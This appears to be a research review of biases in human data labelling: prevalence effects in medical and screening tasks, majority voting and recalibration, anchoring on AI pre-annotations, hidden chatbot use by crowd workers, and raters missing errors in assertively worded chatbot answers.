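Saying "no" more often when positives are rare can be reasonable because prevalence, unlike a random number on the screen, carries information about the answer. Suppose an image's appearance is three times as likely for a positive as for a negative. If half of all images are positives, this one has a 75% chance of being positive. If only a tenth are, the chance is 25%, and a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should say "no". Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, think the response is probably adaptive in most natural situations. It does harm when a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. It also does harm when a developer wants labels that record only what an image shows, because the raters' expectations influence their answers.

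A higher $c$ can come about in two ways. The rater may lean towards "no" before looking, or may look and find less in the image that suggests a positive. Signal detection theory can't separate the two. Trueblood and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, therefore turned to a model of how evidence builds up over time, the diffusion decision model. In this model, evidence moves from a starting point until it reaches a boundary for "yes" or one for "no". A lean before looking puts the starting point closer to "no", which mainly affects quick answers. A change in how the rater evaluates the image alters the drift, the average direction and speed of the evidence, and so affects slow answers too. Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, gives the drift for image $i$ as

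$$\text{drift}_i = u + v\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is a neural network's log odds that the image is a positive, $v$ is the weight on those odds, and $u$ is a shift that applies to every image and can change with prevalence.

The researchers fitted the model to answers from 96 students and 19 medical laboratory professionals. Prevalence mainly shifted the starting point for students, while for professionals it mainly shifted how they evaluated the images. The professionals saw only sets with 50% or 90% positives, so the fit doesn't show how they evaluate images when positives are rare.

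### Students and blood cells

Students judged whether a white blood cell was a blast, an abnormal cell associated with acute leukaemia. Three specialists had supplied the correct answers for 300 images, half of them blasts. In the first experiment, 39 students each worked through 21 blocks of 48 images, with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the second, 57 students each did two blocks of 80 images with 50% blasts, then twelve blocks with either 10% or 90%. The researchers told the students the share of blasts before each block, but gave feedback on their answers only during practice.

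In both experiments, students missed more blasts when blasts were rarer and raised more false alarms when blasts were more common. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

The difference between the two biases may affect which corrections work. Trueblood tried replacing a person's label for an image with the label that person gave most often to similar images, using a neural network to measure similarity. This raised the students' accuracy by up to 6 percentage points, but it lowered the professionals' accuracy from 90% to 84% on the balanced sets and barely changed it at 90% prevalence. Trueblood suggests that the students' errors were more random, whereas professionals misjudged similar images in similar ways. But the professionals also had fewer errors to correct, so replacing their labels was more likely to do harm.

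### When more raters miss more

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used the students' answers to test aggregation. They drew seven answers at random for each image, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors than a single student, but misses became more common at 10% prevalence, as did false alarms at 90%.

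The majority-vote calculation from the first section explains why. For three raters who each recognise a blast with probability $p$, the chance that the majority does so is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers the case where all three raters are right, and the second covers the case where exactly two are. Students who miss 51.1% of blasts have $p = 0.489$, so the sum is $0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484$. A majority vote of three students therefore misses 51.6% of blasts, slightly more than a single student does. The majority vote is less accurate than a single rater for any $p$ between 0 and one half.

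When each rater misses close to half of the positives, a majority vote raises the miss rate only slightly, and even with seven raters the formula gives only 52.4%. If each rater missed 70% of positives, a majority vote of three would miss 78% and a majority vote of seven would miss 87%.

As in the earlier example, the result depends on every item being equally hard. Suppose instead that students miss half of the blasts 20% of the time and the other half 82.2% of the time, which gives the same average of 51.1%. Three raters would then miss about 10% of the easy blasts and 92% of the hard ones, still averaging about 51%. A miss rate above one half is a warning that extra raters may make the labels worse, but it doesn't guarantee it. In the student data, the miss rate at 10% prevalence did rise with the number of raters.

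### The experiment on DiagnosUs

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a Centaur Labs app on which people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. Two of the paper's six authors, Epping and Duhaime, list Centaur Labs as an affiliation. The app's users are an unusual workforce. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with 803 of them, of whom 337 were medical students and 518 said they had joined to improve their skills.

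The contests used the same blood-cell task. A third of the images were gold questions, after which raters saw the correct answer. The other two thirds stood in for production work and had no feedback, but the researchers knew the answers and so could count the errors. Blasts made up 20% of this production stream in every condition. The researchers got that share from a balanced set of 300 images by adding three rotated copies of each normal cell, for a total of 750 images.

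The researchers varied the share of blasts in the gold questions (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer. Some raters answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. The 290 raters fell into four groups of 67 to 75, one for each combination. Only the gold questions counted towards the prizes. Yes-or-no raters competed on accuracy, and slider raters on a score that rewards reporting the probability they actually believe. First prize was $30, and the top twelve all won prizes. The researchers excluded anyone who labelled fewer than 200 images.

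The production stream never changed, so the experiment measured the effect of the gold questions. Raters with balanced gold questions saw about 30% blasts overall, and the others saw 20%. The share of blasts differed only modestly between the groups, but the feedback differed a good deal.

Raters missed more blasts in the production stream and raised fewer false alarms when blasts made up 20% of the gold questions than when they made up 50%. This held for both forms of answer, for single raters and for crowds. At 50%, errors were split much more evenly between misses and false alarms. The table shows the results at 20%. A crowd label combines nine randomly drawn answers, and the last two rows use a correction explained in the next part.

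| Type of answer | Misses, one rater | Misses, crowd of nine | False alarms, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% | 10–15% |
| Probability | 35–40% | Much lower than for yes or no | 10–15% |
| Probability, corrected for each rater | 58% | About 55% | About 3% |
| Probability, corrected for each rater and then for the crowd | – | About 9% | – |

The crowds' false-alarm rate was at most about 3% in all four rows, so aggregation removed most of the false alarms but left many of the misses. In 1,000 production images with 200 blasts, a single yes-or-no rater would miss 70 to 80 blasts and wrongly flag 80 to 120 normal cells, so the total number of "yes" labels would be about right or a little high. The crowd would miss 56 blasts and wrongly flag no more than about 24 normal cells, giving fewer than 170 "yes" labels. The crowd's labels are more accurate, but they make blasts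 look rarer than they are, and a manager who checked only the totals from single raters would not expect this.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) suggests that the shift may occur because people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. At 20% prevalence, this would make the miss rate four times the false alarm rate, and the ratio on DiagnosUs was about three. With balanced gold questions, equal numbers would mean equal rates, and the errors did become more even.

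The prizes offer a simpler explanation. When 20% of the gold questions are blasts, a rater who always says "no" scores 80%, but with balanced gold questions the same rater scores 50%. Raters competing on accuracy had good reason to be stricter about saying "yes" when blasts were rare, regardless of what they saw. The same gold questions determined both the feedback and the prizes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The part of the effect that came from competing for prizes might disappear at a company that pays raters by the hour, as Microsoft did for Bing.

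### Recalibrating the crowd

Asking for probabilities helped the crowds even before any correction, because a probability also shows how sure each rater is. Suppose five raters put the chance of a blast at 40% and four put it at 90%. In a yes-or-no vote, "no" would win five to four, but averaging the probabilities gives 62%, which makes the crowd label "yes".

The averages were still too low. Among images that a crowd had rated between about 29% and 43% likely to be blasts, roughly three quarters were blasts. (This was after a separate correction for each rater.) Epping and colleagues adjusted the probabilities with this formula:

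$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $f(p)$ is the corrected one. Changing $\beta$ moves all the probabilities up or down, while $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the differences between them. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by comparing the probabilities with the correct answers on the gold questions.

With the invented values $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2.25$, a crowd probability of 36% becomes 75%, while 10% stays at about 10%. The correction keeps the images in the same order and raises any probability over roughly 25% to more than 50%, so for yes-or-no labels it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 50% to about 25%. A company that has only yes-or-no votes could try something similar by flagging an image when three of nine raters say "yes". Epping and colleagues didn't test this on their yes-or-no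 votes.

Correcting each rater separately raised the miss rate from 35–40% to 58%. The researchers point out that each rater saw few gold questions. Someone who labelled 200 images would have seen about 67 of them, including about 13 blasts, and it's hard to estimate two numbers well from so few.

More gold questions might not fully solve this. When blasts are rare and hard to identify reliably, a rater's honest estimate of the probability will often be below 50% even for a real blast. Nine raters together have more information than any one of them, but the average of their cautious estimates is also cautious. The crowd correction can make up for this, and it reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms around 3%.

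With the correction, adding raters also reduced the crowd's misses. Without it, the miss rate stayed near 55% however many raters there were, although the three-rater formula would predict a rise from 58%. These results depend on gold questions that resemble the production work. Here, the researchers had divided one pool of images at random between the two. A company whose gold questions are old or unusually easy could get the wrong correction.

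### What the trained classifiers inherited

Epping and colleagues next trained image classifiers on each set of crowd labels. They started with GoogLeNet, a neural network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, and trained 100 versions on each type of label. They tested these against the correct answers on images left out of training, and kept all rotated copies of a cell together in either the training set or the test set.

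When blasts made up 20% of the gold questions, the yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the blasts, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. The classifiers therefore reproduced most of the bias. Some of it may not have carried over because the blasts that raters missed resembled others they had caught. Classifiers also missed more blasts when their labels came from raters who saw 20% blasts in the gold questions than when they came from raters who saw 50%. In the 20% condition, classifiers trained on crowd-corrected probabilities missed the fewest.

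The classifiers' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, even after the crowd correction had been applied to the labels. A developer who uses a model's probabilities to decide which patients need another test would have to correct those probabilities as well as the labels.

A labelling bias carried over to the trained model here, but the test was small, since all 750 images came from 300 original cells. The yes-or-no crowd label was the share of raters who said "yes", so a blast with four votes out of nine entered training as 44%. If a company reduces such a vote to a plain "no", its model has less information to learn from and might reproduce more of the raters' misses.

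### Same direction, different size

| | Students | DiagnosUs raters |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Blasts among all images, from 10% to 90% | Blasts among gold questions, 20% or 50% |
| How people learned the prevalence | The researchers told them | Feedback on gold questions |
| Feedback during the main task | None | On a third of the images |
| Reward | Course credit | Cash prizes |
| Misses when blasts were rare | 51.1% at 10% prevalence | 35–40% at 20% prevalence |

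Students missed more blasts when the announced prevalence was lower, and the platform's raters missed more when the prevalence in the gold questions was lower. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the DiagnosUs figure comes from a higher prevalence and almost everything else about the task differed too. The last row therefore doesn't show that the bias shrinks in production. The 51.1% isn't an upper bound either, since prizes and repeated feedback could make raters stricter than an announcement does.

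Other experiments suggest that feedback matters a great deal. Wolfe used DiagnosUs contests in which raters separated melanomas from harmless moles. Each contest had 80 images, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas, and gave feedback on either every image or none. Raters weren't told which kind of contest they had entered. With feedback, raters at the lower prevalence demanded more evidence before calling an image a melanoma, and they missed more melanomas. Without feedback, they demanded very slightly less evidence at the lower prevalence, but the difference was not significant.

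This comes closer to testing rarity itself than Epping and colleagues' experiment, because the share of positives changed in the whole stream. It suggests that rare positives don't produce the effect if raters can't find out that they're rare. The effect also carried over to the next contest, whichever kind it was. Raters remained stricter after a low-prevalence contest with feedback, and the delay between contests made no significant difference.

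Lyu and colleagues found much the same with blood cells. They tested 25 novices and 21 professionals without telling them what share of the cells were blasts. When that share fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" if they were getting feedback, and neither changed significantly if they weren't. The professionals shifted less than the novices. Some novices did the feedback part first and then started a new part with 50% blasts and no feedback. Their threshold $c$ was then 0.89, compared with 0.04 for novices who hadn't yet had feedback.

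A company could therefore cause this bias with its own quality checks. Raters who train on gold questions with few positives may stay strict long after the feedback stops. Changing the gold questions can help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises laboratory tests of seven changes to the task, including having two people search together. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues suggest using two sets of gold questions, one that matches the production prevalence to measure raters' errors and another with more positives to train them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, the screening version of gold questions, did not improve detection over having two people screen each case, so such questions may be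 a poor substitute for a second rater.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans and colleagues tested the effect on radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's breast-screening queue, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of cases with cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, but each inserted case was read by only one of them. Nine months after this phase, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

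The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that experts miss cancers at work that they are able to find, but weaker evidence that rarity is the reason, because the laboratory session differed from the clinic in other ways. The radiologists knew that they were in a study during the laboratory session, and nothing they reported there affected a patient. In the clinic, a false alarm sends a woman for further tests, so radiologists have a reason to be cautious at any prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been at least as motivated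 with patients who appeared to be real. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) offers some support, since the radiologists it studied performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory on the same mammograms. It therefore seems unlikely that the extra misses came from a general tendency to do worse at work.

According to Evans and colleagues, an earlier laboratory experiment by Gur's team, published in 2003, found that changing the prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases. This does not rule out the effect, because the experiment measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random diseased case more suspicious than a random healthy one. That area does not depend on the reader's threshold for calling a case diseased, so it can stay the same while misses rise. In *The prevalence effect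 in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) went back to a study with 14 readers and examined their confidence ratings. Evans and colleagues describe the change in those ratings as consistent with a shift in the threshold.

Expectations alone may have little effect on experienced readers. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists in three groups the same 30 chest images, half of them abnormal, and varied how many abnormal images the groups expected. According to Health Imaging's trade-press report *Radiology*, they found no evidence that expectations affected the radiologists' interpretative skills. With about seven radiologists per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even if skill was unchanged, expectations could still have changed the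 radiologists' threshold for calling an image abnormal.

Newly trained airport screeners also miss rare targets, according to *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). The screeners searched several sets of bags in which banned objects were rare, except in the fourth set, where they were common. They detected more in the fourth set and remained better when the objects became rare again, according to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. This fits the carry-over on DiagnosUs, although practice could explain part of it, because the set with many objects came late. The screeners were also new to the job, so the result is weak evidence on whether the effect wears off after years at a checkpoint.

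### Rare violations in content moderation

None of these studies measured the prevalence effect in content moderation or the safety labelling of AI outputs, where violations can also be rare. Epping and colleagues warn that the effect's strength and form may differ in such work. Even its direction is uncertain, because moderation categories are often vague and raters may get little feedback.

Under those conditions, people sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people judged, without feedback, whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. They also judged more of the ambiguous research proposals unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare. Raters who see little abuse might start to flag milder comments. This reversal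 has been less consistent than the usual effect, and it can depend on the judges' expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when they were rare.

How often raters miss a violation may also depend on how rare that type of violation is, even when violations overall are common. Medical Xpress (2013) reports on more than 20 million searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Half of the searches contained a banned item, but players found 30 very rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Players may have missed the rare items partly because they had less chance to learn what those items looked like. In a moderation queue where half the posts break some rule, raters could still miss most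 violations of a rule they rarely see broken. Balanced gold questions would help only if they included enough examples of that violation.

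## Reviewing an AI's suggested label

In pre-annotation, a model proposes a label and a rater accepts or corrects it. Companies use it to save time and money, and *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common step in preparing data for uses from self-driving cars to detecting misinformation. The rater only has to decide whether the proposed label is wrong, rather than work out the label. If the model is good, wrong suggestions are rare, so raters may overlook them for the same reason they overlook rare blasts.

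Two further biases could make raters accept wrong suggestions. Anchoring, which also appears in search labels, would pull raters towards a suggestion whether a person or a machine had made it. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on a recommendation because it comes from a machine. Some people instead rely too little on machines. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall.

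### Checking an AI's emissions figures

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited on Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and the figure "according to the AI" for one type of emission in one year. Raters marked the figure correct or incorrect. Everyone checked ten tables, but the results include only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

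The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the raters had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, to give raters a good or bad first impression. Half of the raters could also win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Having to type a correction, rather than only click, made raters mark fewer figures as incorrect. The drop was about 6 percentage points, judging by a regression table in Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the study. Raters who had to type rejected fewer of the right figures. They also accepted more of the wrong ones, though that increase was not significant on its own in the regression. Their labels were no worse overall, with an accuracy of 68% against 66% for raters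 who only had to click, and this difference disappeared in the regression.

Neither the first impression nor the bonus made a difference to the later judgements. But the bonus was small. A rater with an average chance of winning it could expect an extra 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the fee. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the task's difficulty limited accuracy more than a lack of effort did. Raters caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about which figures count. Trying harder doesn't help raters much if they have misunderstood those rules. The null result is therefore weak evidence about production raters who could lose their work over poor labels.

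### When scepticism helps

A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. The dissertation's table seems to conflict with this claim, since it shows larger gaps between some demographic groups and between the fastest quarter of raters and everyone else. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed.

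Sceptics also had an advantage in this experiment because the AI was wrong so often. If raters made each kind of mistake about a third of the time, the dissertation's estimates mean that raters who liked AI accepted roughly 7 percentage points more of the wrong figures than sceptics did, and rejected roughly 3 points fewer of the right ones. When a share $e$ of the suggestions is wrong, the accuracy of the trusting raters compared with the sceptics is, in percentage points,

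$$3(1-e) - 7e$$

With four wrong figures out of seven, this comes to a loss of about 3 points. But the loss becomes a gain when $e$ falls below 30%, and with a model that is wrong one time in ten, the trusting raters would be about 2 points more accurate. This assumes that raters would behave the same way with a better model, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful because the model's errors would be rarer. Still, a company should check how often its model is wrong before concluding from this experiment that it needs sceptical raters.

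The task resembles production work in several ways. Extracting figures from company reports is a real labelling job, and the researchers based the errors on ones that language models had made doing it. Reviewers in practice also accept or correct proposed values. But the researchers wrote the suggestions by hand instead of using a model's output, and across all ten tables either 40% or 70% were wrong. Raters had three screens of instructions and then worked through ten items, so the experiment couldn't show how they would behave after a month.

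The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues list as a limitation. Raters accepted 69% of the errors that broke the task's rules, but they might have picked many of the same wrong figures on their own. The experiment can show that a typing requirement makes raters more accepting, but not how much the suggestions influenced them.

### Suggestions from real models

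*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used suggestions from real models. Its raters, also from Prolific, read 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about Covid and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes came up in each. These labels depend partly on interpretation. Some raters saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's choices as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

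Five raters judged each excerpt. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the raters also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Raters who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three, the suggestions raised agreement with GPT-4 by more than 40 percentage points. Majority voting did not protect against this shared influence. How the suggestions were displayed mattered much less than whether they were shown, and naming AI as the source could have changed the majority figure by at most 6 points. This suggests anchoring more than a special trust in machines, although raters who saw unattributed suggestions may have guessed that they came from AI.

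Showing raters a model's suggestions also raised that model's evaluation score, even though the model itself had not improved. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the raters' majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1's suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who compared several models on such labels would favour whichever one had supplied the suggestions.

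The suggestions also changed the content of the dataset. Unaided raters identified 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing people basing their vaccine decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions identified 19. The suggestions didn't save time. Raters took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though part of the increase may be because they also had to answer whether the suggestions were helpful.

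Only part of the increase in agreement should be counted as bias, because a suggestion can also remind raters of themes that apply. With 20 themes to consider, unaided raters will overlook some. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) provides evidence of such omissions from a routine labelling job of more than 10,000 items, in which raters marked what a text reveals about its speaker. An expert later reviewed items on which the raters and a language model disagreed. When the raters had assigned a label, they were right over 90% of the time for eight of the nine labels. But for many labels, they had found only about half of the cases. For example, the model correctly marked an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but the raters missed it.

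These were disputed items, so the raters probably missed fewer cases in the dataset as a whole. Even so, some of the labels GPT-4 added in Schroeder's experiment may have been improvements, while others may reflect a different understanding of the theme. On "Health Education & Support", GPT-4 scored only 0.20 against unaided raters, and Schroeder and colleagues suspect it used a different definition. Its score was 0.76 against raters who had seen its suggestions, which suggests that they had adopted its definition.

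### What an acceptance rate can and can't show

A company that uses pre-annotation can easily count how often its raters accept a suggestion. But a high acceptance rate may only mean that the model is good. The rate depends on three things: the share of suggestions that are wrong ($e$), the share of right suggestions that raters reject ($o$), and the share of wrong suggestions that they accept ($u$):

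$$\text{acceptance rate} = (1-e)(1-o) + e\,u$$

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many errors raters catch. A 92% rate could come from a model that is right 92% of the time and raters who catch every error, in which case every label is correct. It could also come from a model that is right 80% of the time and raters who reject 2% of its right suggestions but accept 68% of its wrong ones, in which case about 15% of the labels are wrong. A low rate doesn't prove careful review either, because raters may be rejecting correct suggestions.

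A company can measure $u$ by mixing in suggestions it knows are wrong, as Beck and colleagues did. Like other gold questions, these seeded errors have to resemble those in the production work. At the catch rates Beck and colleagues found, a team that seeded only typing errors would conclude that its raters catch four out of five errors, when they might catch fewer than one in three of the errors that require understanding the rules.

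Even $u$ includes mistakes that raters would have made without help, so it is not yet a bias rate. If 69% of raters accept a wrong figure and 60% would have chosen the same figure unaided, the suggestion accounts for only 9 percentage points. The company therefore also needs some raters to label the same items without seeing a suggestion. It could get this comparison at little cost by hiding the suggestion on a small random share of production items. Where the company knows the right answers, it can also measure how much the suggestions help and harm accuracy.

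In a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose between applicants on their own, but they followed a severely biased AI's recommendations around 90% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI and used invented résumés, so the 90% figure can't be applied to real hiring, let alone to labelling. But because participants showed little bias unaided, most of the bias in their later choices must have come from the recommendations.

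### Fact-checking Gemini's answers

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes giving raters AI assistance as models become harder to judge, but warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive answer they are given. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such assistance on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, to a realistic mix of prompts. Raters from Prolific judged whether each sentence was accurate. Better-qualified raters had already established which sentences were accurate.

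The assistant was a model that searched the web before giving a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the raters' was 71.3%. Using the raters' judgments for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

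Jain and colleagues next tried ten forms of assistance for the raters. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better on sentences where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. A company could therefore avoid much of the over-reliance by leaving out the verdict.

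As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that had influenced them most became harmful. This is a serious problem for applying experimental results to production, where raters have far more practice than people in a one-off experiment. A screen design that improves labels in a pilot could have no effect a few weeks later, or make them worse.

The experiment also makes Beck's high error rate look less artificial. The assistant was wrong about 12% of all the sentences but about 40% of those it was unsure of. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes sending low-confidence items to humans as the dominant way of dividing labelling between people and models. Raters then mostly see the suggestions most likely to be wrong. By the calculation above, sceptical raters would do better on those, though trusting raters would do better on a random sample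 of all the suggestions.

Some labelling teams already try to reduce anchoring by changing when raters see suggestions, or how many they see. In *WhoSaidIt*, raters saw the model's label only after they had given their own. This keeps the first judgement independent but gives up much of the time that pre-annotation is meant to save. *Double Triangle Annotation* proposes showing raters the conflicting answers of two models, so that they have to choose between them. This would not catch an error that both models make.

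### Raters who use chatbots without saying so

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which labels a model might have influenced. When a rater privately asks a chatbot for the answer, the requester doesn't know, and can't hide the suggestion or compare the label with one made without help. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality.

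In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts. From keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30% for another summarising task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. These rates may not carry over to human feedback, because summarising is an obvious job to give to a chatbot and most feedback labels take only a few clicks.

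The newest figures are much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who worked on Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the times of the chats to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and used a model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The model classified 1.00% of submissions as AI-assisted, with no clear rise over the three years.

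Most of the 408 people (68%) had done this at least once, but 5% of them made 64% of the assisted submissions. The study's totals imply that even this small group had help with only about 6% of their submissions on average. At these rates, the effect on a large dataset is small, because replacing 1% of the labels can't change any label's share by more than one percentage point. The effect could be larger in a small project if one of the heavy users did much of the work.

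Sehgal and colleagues found assistance even in tasks that take only a few clicks. About half of the assisted submissions involved answers such as choices, ratings or exact values, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal responses. Preference labels consist of these kinds of answers. They counted all assistance, whether or not the study allowed it.

The 1% could be too low, because three quarters of the participants also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. The bigger uncertainty is whether the rate applies to production labelling, where people may repeat one task for weeks. Assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid submissions, which might mean a higher rate in production. Supervision and locked-down labelling tools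 could lower it.

Asking raters whether they use AI probably won't show how many do. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, and an indirect method that hid individual answers gave 14%. But about 63% of Prolific workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it for a study, as in the donated histories, the share of all workers who had done so would be over 40%. The people who donated their histories may have been unusual, but the gap is large enough to make self-reports doubtful.

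Requesters have started to add safeguards. For labels on posts about mental well-being, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned AI, blocked known browser-based AI agents, and flagged raters who copied the text of an item. Bans alone may have little effect. Among assisted submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 where the chat showed that the study prohibited AI, and the workers were paid for all 60. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice.

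## Length, confidence and layout in comparisons of chatbot answers

Raters may respond to the tone, length and layout of a chatbot's answer as well as to its content. Researchers have studied this in experiments, where they change one feature on purpose, and in votes from live chat products, where they can only adjust for the feature afterwards. Raters in one experiment mostly rejected padded answers, but longer answers tend to win in live votes.

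### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers from five models of that time, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave them one of four hidden instructions: to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to use complex language, or to use very simple language. A baseline had no such instruction. Raters from Prolific marked the errors in each answer. Because the instructions could change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves.

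| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but raters reported them less than a third as often. The gap between the researchers' and raters' figures was 5 points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. Part of that increase could occur without bias, because raters who notice one error in five will miss more errors where there are more to find. But such raters would also report more errors in the assertive answers, and these raters reported fewer.

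The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the 22 points are not strictly a bias rate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The percentages also correspond to only about 50 or 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The fall in reported errors is better supported, because it also appeared when Hosking and colleagues ignored the instructions and sorted the answers by how assertive a separate group of raters had found them.

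Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors raters reported, but it did seem to make them miss repetition. Raters found repetition in 3% of the complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15%.

Time pressure may explain much of this. The task instructions asked raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but raters earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so the median rater spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking each for seven kinds of error. Production raters at a company that pays for careful fact-checking would have more time and should depend less on tone, so there is little reason to expect the same miss rates there. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size, especially for claims that are slow to verify.

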